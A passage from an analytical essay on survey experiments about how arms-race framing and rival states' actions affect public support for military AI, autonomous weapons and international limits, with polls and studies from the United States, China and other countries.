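A more basic limitation of the experiment as a test of race framing is that every group saw the framing. The control group had also read about an arms race, and the investment statement mentioned falling behind China. The experiment can therefore show only the effect of hearing more about a race on people who have just heard about one. Many Americans also thought that China was already doing well. In the same survey, 53 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States gave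 American research those ratings. By June 2026, Americans were three times as likely to name China as the more advanced country in AI as to name their own, although many were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A message about Chinese progress may have little effect on people who have believed in it for years.

The two statements also give a rough test of zero-sum thinking. A zero-sum thinker should want more military AI and reject cooperation that gives up advantages. If many people thought this way, agreement with one statement should strongly predict disagreement with the other. The correlation between answers was only −0.05, where −1 would mean perfect opposition and 0 no relationship. Most Americans seem not to have seen the two policies as alternatives, though some may tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

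### When another country builds the weapon first

Two polls suggest that Americans are more likely to support developing AI for military use if others are already doing so. In 2018 Brookings found that 30 percent of American internet users wanted to develop AI for warfare, rising to 45 percent if adversaries were already developing it. Opposition fell from 39 to 25 percent. In 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that support rose from 39 to 53 percent if another country was developing them. Although the headline names China, the condition was about another country in general.

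The polls found similar rises of 15 and 14 points, but neither was presented as a randomised experiment. If the same people answered both versions of a question, seeing the second version may have made them think they should change their answer. Gallup also overstates its result by calling support "conditional" on other nations developing the weapons first. Of every hundred people, 39 supported the weapons without the condition, and 47 did not support them even with it. The condition made a difference to about one person in seven, which was enough to produce a majority.

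A 2025 preprint, *AI on the Battlefield?*, tested the same idea with random assignment and 2,500 American respondents. People became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. The preprint concludes that security concerns can override opposition to the weapons, but the result for allies complicates this, because a British or Japanese weapon does not threaten the United States. Respondents may have assumed that rivals would soon have the technology too. They may also have taken an ally's programme as a sign that the weapons were useful or respectable, in which case fear would not explain the whole effect.

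The same preprint found that news of a rival's weapons made Americans want such weapons more but did not affect their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A government that refuses a treaty because its rival is arming treats whether to arm and whether to accept limits as one decision, but in the assurance game a state can arm and still want limits, much as Ukraine did at the Geneva talks.

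### Evidence from China and other countries

Most of these experiments used only Americans, but three studies from 2026 include Chinese respondents. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the stated risk that a weapon would hit the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries reacted to the risk in similar ways. The type of enemy had no significant effect, which is mild evidence against the idea that a threatening state makes people accept weapons they would otherwise reject. But an aggressive state is not necessarily a rival that is ahead in AI, and because people also fear terrorists, comparing the two may hide an effect that both enemies have.

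Chinese respondents supported the weapons more than the others did. By contrast, in a December 2018 Ipsos poll commissioned by campaigners for a ban, 60 percent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 59 percent in Russia and 52 percent in the United States, according to Amnesty International. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, or differences in the questions may explain the gap. People in China may also be cautious when answering survey questions about military policy, and it is not known whether that raises or lowers the reported support.

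In the largest of the three studies, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China and the United States, about rules for AI in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents considered rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

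Across all countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and the preference was about as strong for warfare as for the other two uses. In China it was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.072, meaning a gap at least that large would appear about 7 percent of the time if people had no preference). Lundgren and Tallberg did not mention a race, so their respondents may not have considered that a rival might choose innovation. When an April 2026 poll gave American voters both sides of that trade-off, a majority still preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. That question was about AI in general, and voters might answer differently about weapons.

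The third study is a survey without an experiment, but it bears on the claim that rivals are irresponsible. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, and how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. We would expect this if calling rivals irresponsible increased support, but people who distrust Russia may differ from others in many ways, and without random assignment we can't tell whether the distrust caused the support. In Britain and the United States, greater support was instead associated with trust in the United States.

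Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as riskier for society were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. If so, warnings about AI could sometimes increase support for military AI, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk message seemed to reduce it slightly. The two results are compatible, because that message was about the danger of the race itself, while Jungherr and colleagues asked about dangers such as unemployment and loss of control.

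In all nine countries, including China, people were least willing to accept a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. In a February 2026 poll of Americans reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 49 percent preferred researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while only 21 percent wanted to develop and deploy them. Research without deployment is a sensible position for someone who fears falling behind but would rather not be the first to deploy such weapons.

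### From a survey answer to a treaty

Respondents in these experiments read one paragraph and have perhaps a minute to think about it. Officials hear about races for years, from colleagues whose budgets may depend on them, so the experiments could easily understate the effect of that repetition. They could also overstate it, because in real politics someone usually argues the other side. None of the experiments shows how long an effect lasts. The choices are also hypothetical, so respondents can say they would give up an advantage over China without having to do it.

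Public opinion also has a weak connection to treaty decisions. Horowitz argued in his lecture that it shapes foreign policy, and experiments showing that polling data can change politicians' views give this some support. But Lundgren and Tallberg find that of the major powers' approaches to AI, the American one, which emphasizes innovation and lets companies govern themselves, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. Few voters choose a president based on the candidate's position on the CCW. Public opinion probably sets loose limits on what a government can do about autonomous weapons, while diplomats work out the details of a protocol.

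Experiments on the people who make these decisions would therefore be more useful, but they have mostly addressed other subjects, such as how far senior American officers trust AI to advise on strategy. Even some good studies of the public do not test rivalry. For example, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative American sample, but they varied how much autonomy a weapon had. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did. If officials resemble these respondents, surveys of the general public will make governments look more cautious than they are.

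### Does support for limits depend on the rival?

Governments often say they could accept a limit only if their rivals did. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly for military AI by telling some people that a rival has accepted a limit and others that it has refused, so there is no reliable estimate of how much a rival's acceptance would change support for a limit. The rise of about 14 points in the polls is not a substitute, because it measures support for building weapons, and someone may want to match a rival's weapons and still support a limit on both countries.

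The preference for international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is slightly more relevant to fear of falling behind. An international rule would also bind rivals, at least on paper, so people who care a great deal about reciprocity should strongly prefer it to a national one. Across the seven countries, respondents preferred international rules by only about three points, although the preference was stronger for warfare. With all three uses of AI combined, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents favoured national rules. This suggests that reciprocity is not decisive for most people, but the evidence is weak because respondents may have liked the idea of binding a rival but disliked international organisations, or doubted that the rival would obey.

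A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could describe one specific limit, such as a ban on drones that hunt people, and tell respondents at random that China had accepted or refused it. They could also vary whether inspectors would be able to catch a cheat. In the terms of the game model, people who supported the limit only when China accepted it and inspectors could check would be looking for enough confidence to pass the first threshold, while people who refused even then might be above the second, where zero-sum thinking rules out restraint. (They might also just like the weapon, so the researchers would have to ask why.)

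Such a study would have to be much larger than Zhang and Dafoe's. It would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference. Detecting a 14-point difference would take only about 200 people per group, so researchers could look for one that large among military officers or diplomats. Running the same experiment in China, with the United States as the country that accepts or refuses, would show whether people on both sides attach the same condition.
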